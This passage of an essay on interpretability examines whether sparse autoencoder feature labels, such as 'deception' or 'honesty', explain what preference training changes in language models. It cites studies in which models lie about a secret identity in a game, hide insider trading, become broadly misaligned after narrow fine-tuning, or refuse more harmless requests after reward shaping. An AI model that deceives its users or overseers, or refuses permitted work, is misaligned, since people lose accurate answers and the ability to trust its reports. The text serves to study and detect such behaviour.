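A list of features that rose in training, with a reason for each, is open to the same criticism. The honesty feature may have risen as a by-product of training on longer answers. Even if the feature now helps the model tell the truth, that doesn't establish that training on honest answers raised it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed rival mechanisms. Each appeared valid, but they can't both be right. The **rival test** therefore requires an account to do better than a different or random account of the same facts. To pass, the sentence must do better than one that cites an equal number of randomly chosen features, changed by similar amounts. It must also do better than the most plausible dull alternatives on cases where their predictions differ. These alternatives include vagueness, more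 frequent refusals and a different label for the same feature.

### Predicting before seeing the result

A developer who already knows the result can adjust an explanation until it fits. Peter Lipton used this risk to explain why a successful prediction often supports a theory more than an equally good fit to known data. Someone making a prediction can't fudge the theory to fit data they don't yet have. Hindsight bias makes fudging hard to notice, because the adjusted explanation seems to be what everyone expected all along.

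Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the data available to its author, and fruitfulness, which is how well it fits data that nobody had yet. They compare the two to a network's performance on its training and test sets. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and express it with a score:

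- hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here k(E) is the complexity of explanation E, and E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Suppose the honesty account gives a probability of 90% to what happened in 18 out of 20 models, and 10% to what happened in the other two. A developer could add "except in those two models" to raise both low probabilities to 90%. Using base-2 logarithms, this adds 2 × log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 6.3 bits, to the first term. But there are 190 ways to pick two models out of 20, so naming the exceptions takes at least log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits, and the score falls. The formula doesn't penalise replacing "honesty" with "apology" if both labels fit the 20 models equally well, so those data give no reason to prefer either label.

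Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that autoencoder explanations may be too easy to vary by this standard. Some features help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on what the model does, so they work like free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary or let more features fire at once, often without a clear reason.

An account passes the **prediction test** if it correctly predicts what happens in new cases. For the sentence to pass, a developer would have to state before training which features will move and how far, and then in which conversations the model will be honest and in which it will still lie. The predicted failures matter most, because anyone who expects training to work would predict the successes. The new cases should also differ from the training conversations in ways that matter to the account. Otherwise the developer could do well by assuming that the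 model will behave as before.

Passing this test isn't enough, since models can predict well without explaining. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear but didn't explain their motion. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) cite experiments by Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the paths accurately, but probing showed that they hadn't learned Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers can't count on extracting explanatory structure after training, and must encourage it while the model learns. They are writing about scientific discovery rather than safety, but their argument supports the advocates' preference for training with interpretable components, though it doesn't show that the components now in use provide the right structure.

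### Can a simplified account still explain?

No account of a large network in terms of labelled features is strictly true, because the labels are approximate and the reconstructions leave errors. Requiring explanations to be exactly true would rule out these accounts, along with most of science.

On Michael Strevens's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explanation can leave out details, or even get them wrong, if they make no difference to what it explains. For example, when a rock breaks a window, its exact path affects how the glass shatters but not whether it shatters, so an explanation of why the window broke can omit or misstate the path. A deliberate falsehood can even be informative, because it shows the reader which details don't matter.

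So an account that ignores a fifth of the model's activations could still explain why the model lies less in the test conversations, if the missing fifth makes no difference to lying there. Developers can partly check this by intervening on the missing part. The omission is much harder to justify when the account is meant to explain safety in general, because it then has to include anything that could make the model lie in any situation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but not for guaranteeing how a critical system will behave.

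Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* suggests that a simplified account would be justified by evidence connecting it to the thing it describes. Sullivan argues that a lack of such evidence, called link uncertainty, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network, and that the network's complexity doesn't by itself prevent scientists from doing so. Doctors can learn something from a network that classifies skin cancers because they have independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs may be equally accurate on its data, but it gives scientists little understanding because they have much less evidence about what connects faces to orientation.

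Sullivan was writing about networks as models of the world. When developers describe a network with labelled features, the dictionary of features is the model and the network is its target, but the same requirement makes sense. A short list of labels isn't a better explanation than a long one just because people can follow it. The list needs evidence linking its features to what goes on in the network, and linking that activity to how the network behaves in conversation. The four tests are ways to gather that evidence.

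With enough evidence, a developer could defend the narrower claim that, in conversations like those tested, the model lies less than before mainly because training strengthened feature 4,102, which the developer calls honesty. Someone could disprove this claim by restoring the feature to its old level and finding that the model doesn't lie more as a result.

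## Do the labels name what the features do?

The claim that training strengthened feature 4,102 can be true even if "honesty" is the wrong name for it. But someone who reads that training strengthened "honesty" will expect the model to admit its mistakes in conversations nobody has tested.

We can apply the philosophers' tests to the labels themselves. If a developer labels a feature "deception", others will assume that it fires when there is deception, and usually also that turning it up or down changes how much the model deceives. The relevance test is whether deception makes a difference to when the feature fires, and the intervention test is whether changing the feature changes the deception. The rival test is whether the label fits any better than the labels people would get by applying the same procedure to something random.

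### Deception features in a game of lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried the first two tests on lies that were easy to recognise. They wrote a transcript of the first five rounds of a game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler, and told each model that it was the secret leader of the Fascist team. In the sixth round, other players asked the model which team it was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them, and a model that told the truth would probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once. The result was the same for all six models tested on a non-political version about snails and slugs.

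The game produces blatant lies on demand, which let DeLeeuw and colleagues check what the labelled features were doing while the models lied. It isn't evidence of how often models lie unprompted, because the prompt told them to play "ruthlessly".

The researchers first examined Google's Gemma 2 with the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, searching the automatically written feature labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The results were similar for transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a model playing a stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

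They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with an autoencoder and dashboard from Goodfire. They picked more than 100 features by hand, including some for deception, identity and reporting, and adjusted them between −1 (complete suppression) and +1 (the maximum). The model still claimed to be a snail when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at either extreme. Adjusting a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering with the dashboard worked for at least one ordinary topic.

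DeLeeuw and colleagues list three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made it lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered truthfully. So a feature labeled as grammatical did more to make the model confess than any single feature labeled as related to deception.

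These results are preliminary. The researchers had no paid computing, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They examined the internals of only a few of the 38 models, and they describe the deception features as mostly dormant without giving a rate. The steering result may be less independent of the first result than it seems. Suppressing a feature that isn't firing removes nothing, so if Llama's deception features were as inactive as Gemma's, we should expect suppression to fail. Turning a feature up on prompts the model normally answers truthfully is a better test, and only one feature passed it.

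The labels may even have been accurate, if the features respond to writing about deception rather than to lying. A labeller sees the texts on which a feature fires. If those are reports of fraud, "deception" is a reasonable name, but using the feature as a lie detector would be a mistake, because a news report about fraud has little in common with a sincere-sounding speech by a player who is lying.

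### A label can fit well and still miss most lies

A label can fit most of a feature's strongest firings even when the feature misses most cases of what the label names. In an invented example, a labeller reads a feature's 40 strongest firings and finds deception in 36 of them, so the label "deception" fits 90%. A developer then runs the model on 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are lies. The feature fires on 6 honest answers and 50 of the lies, so it misses the other 950 lies.

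- Precision, the share of firings that are lies: 50 / 56, or about 89%
- Recall, the share of lies on which the feature fires: 50 / 1,000, or 5%

The label easily passes the relevance test. The feature fires on 5% of lies but on less than 0.1% of honest answers, so it is about 75 times as likely to fire on a lie as on an honest answer. The developer should read any answer on which it fires, but learns almost nothing when it doesn't fire. Of the 9,944 answers on which it doesn't fire, 950 are lies, which is 9.6%, compared with 10% of all answers. A report that the deception feature hardly fires in a new model would therefore be almost no evidence that the model is honest.

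The usual label scores don't reveal the problem. In a common version of detection scoring, the judge model sees 50 texts that make the feature fire and 50 random texts that don't. In the example, about 45 of the firing texts would be lies, as would about 5 of the silent ones. A judge that guessed "fires" for every lie and only for lies would be right about 45 texts in each half, giving the label a score of 90%. The 950 missed lies barely lower the score because they make up a small share of the silent texts.

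The choice of texts can also mislead the labeller. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. According to the summary in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a neuron's apparent meaning varied with the dataset used to identify it, possibly because the neuron responded to several things. For example, a neuron might seem to stand for defeat in sports reports and for burnt food in recipes. Each set of top examples would support a clear label, and researchers would notice the conflict only if they compared the two. Someone who labels an autoencoder feature from its strongest firings in one collection of text can make the same mistake.

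### How a concept gets divided among features

If an autoencoder divides a concept among several features, which is called feature splitting, even careful labelling can't give any one of them high recall for that concept. For example, instead of one feature for deception, the autoencoder might learn separate features for fraud, bluffing in games and excuses.

To measure splitting on text with known content, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar and recorded each one's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained autoencoders on two small models' activations on these sentences. Most features responded to no more than one of the four concepts, which makes labelling easier, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe kept improving noticeably as it was given more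 features, until it had at least 10. Deception is more complex than tense or sentiment, so there is little reason to expect a single feature to capture it.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. It happens when a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a broad one, as the elephant feature did with words beginning with "e". Suppose the toy autoencoder's three features, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), stand for deception, identity and false identity, and a lie about somebody's identity produces the activation (3, 4). As before, the autoencoder encodes this activation with only the third feature, at a strength of 5. The deception feature therefore has a strength of 0, even though a probe along the same direction would give 3.

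A labeller couldn't see this from the deception feature's top examples, which would all be deceptive, because the feature doesn't fire on the exceptions. Absorption might explain why deception features didn't fire in the Secret Agenda game, where every lie was about identity, but nobody has shown that it does. When DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted features related to identity, the model often broke down into repetitions such as "I am is", which doesn't settle the question.

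### Labels for things that are random

A label may fit the examples because people and language models are good at finding a common theme. One way to check this is to measure how well the same procedure does when there is much less to find.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version had a larger advantage in the smaller models. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the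 scores fell to near chance, so the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure.

Features can get good labels even in a random network, which has learned nothing. Such a network still responds fairly consistently to the word "Tuesday", so an autoencoder can find a feature for it, and a labeller can name that feature correctly. The label is true, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on just one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests that they were more abstract. The researchers don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, but their result means that a developer can't tell from a high average label score whether a "deception" feature tracks deception or just words like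 "fraud".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested four current designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. The autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. Nearly all of these were the most common ones, which is a problem for detecting behaviour that is dangerous but rare.

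The exception was a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all were equally common. But on real activations, partly random versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of other designs, so its success may depend on how simple the artificial data were.

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed one component at random values or kept it close to them. The headline results compare full training with the partly random version that did best on each measure:

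| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The label score is the share of test texts for which a judge correctly guessed whether the feature fired. The editing test checks, for example, whether someone can change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language spoken in Paris stays French.

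How damaging these results are depends on how random the partly random versions were. The version that scored 0.87 required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). A feature can still learn under this constraint. If r is the random direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f meets the requirement and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. The encoder, which determines when each feature fires, was also free to learn. The labels describe when features fire, so we should expect this version to get good labels.

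When the encoder was fixed at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Across all the models, layers and random versions, full training did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. So trained autoencoders do beat random ones, but often by little. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the random directions to 0.95, which cuts the room for learning from 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general, and that seems right. Directions that had to stay close to random ones can get a label score of 0.87, so a score of 0.90 isn't much evidence that the autoencoder found the directions the model uses.

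### Detecting a concept without producing it

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with better feature labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each autoencoder an average label score and an average steering score. To score steering, they turned up a feature, such as one labelled "cake", and had a judge model give the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it involved cake, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero.

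They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Each pair of autoencoders agrees if the one with the better label score also steers better, and disagrees if it steers worse. Leaving aside ties,

- τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the autoencoders' label scores and their steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The two measures therefore ranked about 65% of the 4,005 pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A developer who chose between two of these autoencoders by their label scores would pick the worse one for steering about a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a tau of 0.54, and there was no clear sign of it among the least sparse.

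Steering also worked poorly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang, Hu and colleagues turned up one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. When they steered with the features that had the largest effects, the average score on Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.13 to 0.33.

After this selection, an autoencoder's label score no longer predicted how much its steering improved (tau = −0.07). This doesn't quite show that well-labelled features steer no better than others, because an autoencoder that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage improvement. The study also compares averages for whole autoencoders, so its results can't show whether any particular label is right.

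Part of the explanation may be that a model has different features for detecting a concept in what it reads and for controlling that concept in what it writes. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found this separation. If a "flattery" feature detects flattery in the user's message, turning it up may do little to the model's own tendency to flatter.

Mueller and colleagues accounted for this by using gradients to choose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept in the output. Steering with that feature strengthened the intended concept but also changed many unrelated ones. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in all the unrelated ones, so a score of 0.25 means that the unrelated concepts changed four times as much in total. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 for most combinations of model and autoencoder, although the best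 individual features scored far higher. Their measurements without steering hadn't revealed this problem and had suggested that most features stood for a single concept.

When they steered with two features at once, the effects added up almost exactly. If a developer has measured everything that each feature does, they can therefore predict fairly well what two will do together, whatever the labels say. But these experiments covered only four concepts in artificial sentences and two small models. (One of the researchers, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, works at Goodfire, which has no obvious commercial interest in finding that steering is imprecise.)

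### What better labels, clusters and interventions repair

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that many of these failures come from poor labelling. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of having a language model write them. They treated each feature in Gemma 2 9B as a detector for each tag, such as "baseball", and scored the match with a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The invented "deception" feature has an ordinary F1 of only about 0.09, so this method would probably not label it "deception", even though that label fits 90% of its strongest firings.

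They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and steered with them. On several sites, this worked about as well as LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights, though asking the model to write about the topic worked better. They also filtered out features with little measured effect on the output, but this made only a modest difference. These results are the best evidence here that a label based on when a feature fires can also describe what it does, and they suggest that the weak relationship in the study of 90 autoencoders is partly due to bad labels.

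Better labelling removes the reliance on top examples, at least for concepts that somebody has already tagged. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their score to penalise false alarms heavily, because people who tag posts often leave out secondary topics. Misses would matter more to someone trying to catch lies. They would also need a large collection of known lies, whereas people already tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". If no feature matches the concept well, better labelling will only show that none does.

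Another reply is that researchers should look for concepts in clusters of features. Suppose ten features like the invented one each fire on a different 50 lies and 6 honest answers. Together they fire on 500 of the 1,000 lies, and when none of them fires, the probability of a lie falls from 10% to about 5%. Reading features together can also correct for absorption. In the toy case, the deception feature is at 0, but the false-identity feature contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 along the deception direction, the same value the probe would read.

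Korznikov and colleagues object that people usually label and steer features one at a time. They also found that partly random autoencoders remained competitive when a classifier could use five features, with the best scoring 3 to 8% lower than the trained ones. But their results give the defenders some support, because on the layer the researchers studied most closely, going from one feature to five raised accuracy more with full training (from 0.72 to 0.85) than with the best partly random version (from 0.69 to 0.80).

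DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with the overall pattern of feature activity than with labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to get it to trade on inside information, and the pattern separated cases where it traded from cases where it refused. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", so the pattern may reflect how much the texts dealt with placing a trade rather than whether the model was doing something wrong.

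To assemble a cluster, a developer needs examples of the concept, and could simply use those examples to train a probe instead. Mueller and colleagues found that ordinary probes identified known concepts substantially better than features did. Clusters can repair splitting and absorption, but mostly for concepts the developer already knew to look for, while much of the appeal of an autoencoder is that it might reveal unknown ones.

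The last reply is to check labels by intervention. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering is a causal experiment, so if turning up a feature reliably produces the labelled concept, the label isn't just an accident of the dataset. This test can reveal features that detect a concept without producing it. Checking for off-target effects requires the developer to measure other concepts too, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage".

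The effects of an intervention are also much easier to judge for some labels than for others. Anyone can see whether a text mentions bananas, but judging whether steering has made a model more deceptive requires knowing what is true and what the model had reason to believe. In the Secret Agenda game, the researchers know both because they assigned the model its team. In most real conversations nobody has that information, so developers can properly check a "deception" label only in situations they have set up themselves.

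## Do accounts in labelled features predict what training will change?

An account of training usually draws on hundreds of labels, so it may be right overall even if many of the labels are wrong. For example, if most of the features that rise in training have labels about formatting, the model is probably learning something about formatting. We can also test the account by comparing it with what training does to the model, without settling what any single feature stands for.

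### An adapter that can only move features

Ferrao and colleagues call their method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL). Despite the name, they trained it on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The only part they trained was the adapter, at layer 12, which reads the activation x at each token and works out a change for every feature in the dictionary:

- z = Wx + b
- v = sign(z) × ReLU(|z| − τ)
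- f′ = ReLU(f + v)
- x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

Training determines W, b and the thresholds τ. The list f holds each feature's current strength, and D, the matrix of feature directions, turns strengths back into activations. A proposed change smaller than its threshold becomes zero, and the last ReLU keeps each feature's strength from going below zero.

Suppose "bold type" fires at 2 and "honesty" at 3, all thresholds are 0.5, and the adapter's changes before thresholding are +1.5 to "bold type", −4 to "honesty" and +0.3 to "elephants". After thresholding, these become +1, −3.5 and 0. "Bold type" rises to 3, "honesty" falls to 0, the minimum, and "elephants" is unchanged. The model continues with an activation moved by +1 along the "bold type" direction and −3 along the "honesty" direction.

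This design meets one of the sceptics' objections, because training the adapter can't alter the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But the adapter does read that part, so whether it raises or lowers a feature can still depend on unlabelled information.

### Style, alignment and the preference loss

To find out what the adapter had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V3, sort the features by their labels. "Alignment" features had labels about topics such as ethics, honesty, violence or refusal, and "style" features had labels about things such as punctuation, lists, headings or code formatting. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to each category and measured the preference loss, which falls as the probability per token of preferred answers rises relative to that of rejected ones. With their settings, a model that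 gave both answers in every pair the same probability per token would have a loss of about 5.0.

| Changes switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the starting model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

On the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, and switching off the alignment changes undid about 1%. The researchers call this "style-hacking" because the adapter fit the preference data mostly by changing how answers look. The account easily passes the relevance test on this model. On the larger model, style accounted for only 21% of the improvement and alignment for 6%. More than half survived with both switched off, so style and alignment don't explain most of what that adapter learned.

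The comparison also lacks a good baseline. Ferrao and colleagues compare their results with what we would see if every feature mattered equally, but some features are much more active than others. In the smaller model, the style features account for about half of all feature activity, against 15 to 20% in the larger one. Switching off any set of features with half the activity might raise the loss a good deal. Switching off a random set matched for activity would show how much of the effect is due to style.

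These results depend on how accurately DeepSeek sorted the labels into categories. One of the researchers sorted 300 labels per category by hand for each model, without seeing DeepSeek's answers. Agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the larger model, DeepSeek picked out only 23 of the 67 labels that the researcher put under style. This error probably makes style look less important than it was, because the missed features stayed switched on. For the smaller model, the researcher agreed with only 27 of the 49 labels that DeepSeek put under alignment. Even if the wrongly included features had no effect, style features would still matter about 21 times as much per feature as alignment features in the smaller model, and 3 times as much in the larger.

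These checks compare two readings of the same labels, so they can't show whether the labels are right, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. When the smaller model answered questions about Broadway actors, the names of American states and the music of the 1920s, the adapter raised the same features most strongly each time. Their labels concerned legal proceedings, the start of a document and mathematical notation. The answers contained no legal argument or mathematics, but they did contain stray formatting marks and words run together without spaces. Someone who read the labels in advance would be unlikely to have predicted these errors. The label for legal proceedings presumably describes texts in which the feature fires, while the adapter was using some other effect the feature has on the output.

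### What happened when style was off limits

Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that couldn't adjust the style features. If the original adapters had improved style at the expense of substance, the new ones should do better on substance. With the new adapters, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 on the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 on the larger. The larger model's gain is small enough to be noise, but weaker training can't fully explain the smaller model's gain, because that model scored only 55.8 before any training.

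The larger model's arithmetic score recovered from 0% to 18.6%, but the smaller model's fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to how central style features are to each model, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the scores. Answer quality remained poor. In comparisons with a reference model's answers, the larger model won 34.7% before training, 0.2% with the ordinary adapter and 5.6% with the adapter that couldn't use style. Style-hacking therefore explains at most a small part of the collapse.

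The larger model's original adapter relied on style features that it didn't need, which further complicates the account. Switching off its style changes after training raised its loss from 2.46 to 3.21, but the adapter trained without them reached 2.62, nearly as low as the original. We can't tell from the labels whether the new adapter found a way to fit the preferences that had nothing to do with style, or used some of the many style features that DeepSeek missed.

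Ordinary training also may not learn what the adapter learned. Ferrao and colleagues prove that, for a given input, a limited change to the weights of later layers could have the same effect as the adapter, but the benchmarks suggest that ordinary training often does something else. On the smaller model, ordinary training with the same data raised the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 61.4, while the adapter barely changed it. On the larger model, an ordinarily trained version could still do arithmetic, while the version with the adapter lost that ability entirely. An auditor who inferred from the smaller model's adapter that these preference data teach style and hardly any truthfulness would have been wrong about the ordinarily trained model, at least as measured by TruthfulQA.

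### Forecasting what preference data will teach

An account that developers write before training is harder to adjust to the results. Bhalla and colleagues tried to write such an account for Llama 3.1 8B and the roughly 260,000 answer pairs in Dolci. Because an autoencoder often splits a concept among many features, they grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters. They also sorted the answer pairs into 512 groups by subject matter. They ignored which answer people or models had preferred, so that the groups wouldn't already reflect those preferences.

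For each pair of answers and each cluster, they took the share of the cluster's features that fired only in the preferred answer and subtracted the share that fired only in the rejected one. If a cluster has 10 features, of which 4 fire only in the preferred answer and 1 fires only in the rejected one, the pair scores 0.3. If pairs about medicine average 0.3 and all other pairs average 0.1, the data favour that cluster by an extra 0.2 when the subject is medicine. They kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data. A companion method starts from kinds of prompt and identifies which features the preferred answers to those prompts contain.

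They then trained the model, had the original and trained versions answer prompts from Dolci, and compared the actual change in each cluster with the forecast. For the dataset-wide forecasts, R² was 0.9, meaning the forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much clusters changed. For forecasts about particular kinds of prompt, it was 0.58. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model has few examples from which to learn anything specific to them.

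An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it doesn't depend on the labels. It compares predicted feature activity with observed feature activity, so it would still be 0.9 if the labels were shuffled and the cluster for refusals was called "cookery". It also isn't clear how much the features contribute to the prediction. Preference training makes a model's answers more like the preferred ones, so a forecast based on counting words might also do well. And since the prompts came from the training dataset, the figure is little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be in unfamiliar situations.

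The labels matter when someone uses them to predict behaviour. A language model wrote a description of each cluster, and the researchers checked the descriptions by browsing examples. Some of Dolci's preferred answers comply with harmful requests, so the researchers expected training to weaken the model's refusals. After training, harmful answers on separate safety benchmarks rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. They also rose in two Olmo models trained on the same preference data. These benchmarks don't use the autoencoder, so they are an independent check of the prediction.

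The method for particular kinds of prompt turned up four odder predictions, and all four behaviours increased after training:

- The model named the benchmark that a description came from in 25% of cases, up from 8%.
- In answers to 100 prompts about sensitive subjects, it gave 412 web links that didn't work, up from 37.
- Its praise for users who asked physics questions rose from 1.3 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale.
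- Its score for the recurring tropes of Dolci's fan fiction about ponds and dying fish rose from 3.3 to 3.9.

This is a success on the prediction test, because the general purpose of preference training wouldn't have led anyone to expect an elevenfold increase in broken links. But Bhalla and colleagues say they selected "some of the most interesting and egregious results", and they don't give the number of label-based forecasts that failed. They predicted the direction of each change but not its size. They also read the underlying examples, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed beyond helping them find the right examples.

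### Acting on the forecasts

If the examples in a cluster taught the model a behaviour, removing them should mostly prevent the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues tested this for two of the four behaviours, and neither decreased. The trope score was 3.91 without the fan-fiction cluster, compared with 3.87 after ordinary training. The model named the benchmark in 28% of cases without the cluster of benchmark descriptions, compared with 25% after ordinary training. The labelled clusters therefore correctly indicated which behaviours would increase, but their examples weren't the main cause, or at least weren't necessary. The researchers later found a much larger set of similar fan fiction in data from an earlier stage of the Olmo training pipeline, and suggest that preference training may have amplified a habit the model already had.

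Only the number of broken links fell by a statistically significant amount. A plain text search reduced it the most, from 412 to 354, by removing 9,732 answer pairs whose preferred answer contained a link. This undid about 15% of the increase. Reward shaping reduced the number only to 399. Most of the increase remained after the search had removed every preferred answer in which it could find a link, so something else in the data must also encourage the model to supply links, and it is missing from the account in labelled features.

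Refusals were much easier to control. The researchers shaped the reward to favour refusals and tested four models:

| Model | Harmful answers before preference training | After ordinary training | With reward shaping | Harmless requests answered, ordinary | Harmless requests answered, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 98.0% | 80.4% |
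| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 85.6% |

Scores for general ability stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary training. The shaped models did refuse more harmless requests, and three of the four refused more of them than they had before preference training. The table also flatters the method a little, because it shows the best setting for each model where the researchers tried several. (Tulu was trained on different preference data, so its loss of refusals doesn't test the forecast from Dolci.)

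These results are good evidence that reward shaping works, but the direction it used wasn't a labelled autoencoder feature. It was a model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The labelled clusters helped reveal the problem, but reward shaping fixed it using a direction computed for that purpose.

Formatting was a fairer test of labelled features, because a text search can count bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes exactly. The researchers tried to reduce one habit at a time. With linear probes, the other habits declined too, as if each probe were detecting formatting in general. Autoencoder features had smaller off-target effects, but they also reduced the targeted habit less. Feature splitting would explain both results. If bold type has separate features in web text and in scientific documents, penalising one of them leaves tables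 alone but also leaves some of the bold type. A narrow label can therefore be a better guide to which habits an intervention will spare than to how much of the targeted habit it will remove.

The researchers explain why reward shaping, inoculation prompting, steering and filtering work by treating them as ways of doing the same thing. One weakness of this explanation is that inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals. In a simpler experiment, where the researchers planted traits such as a fondness for the word "goblin" in about 5% of the data, most of the methods reduced the trait substantially. Unlike in the prompt-specific experiments, they knew which examples taught the trait because they had written them.

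### Removing a concept while a model learns

Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for the broad malice that a model can pick up from narrow training data, such as insecure code or bad financial advice. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent it by removing chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. For an activation h and an unwanted direction d of length 1, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) replaces h with

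- h′ = h − (h · d)d

If the activation h is (3, 4) and the removed direction d is (1, 0), the later layers receive h′ = (0, 4). They can't use the removed direction, so training has to fit the data another way. Casademunt and colleagues reported that removing directions like this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold.

CAFT depends on people interpreting the candidate directions correctly. We would expect a large reduction in misalignment if they had chosen well. But to attribute the reduction to their interpretation, we would also need to know how much misalignment falls when people remove directions chosen at random or by a procedure that ignores meaning.

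Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a related method that chooses features without reading their labels. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and compared its features with those of the original model on 44 prompts. From the features that had changed most, they selected those that could make the original model misbehave when steered one way and make the misaligned model behave when steered the other way. They kept 20. They then trained the original model again with a penalty for strengthening those features:

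- penalty = λ × ReLU(z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's strength in the model being trained and z₀ is its strength in the original model. A feature with strength 2 in the original adds 9λ to the loss if it rises to 5 and nothing if it falls to 1. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

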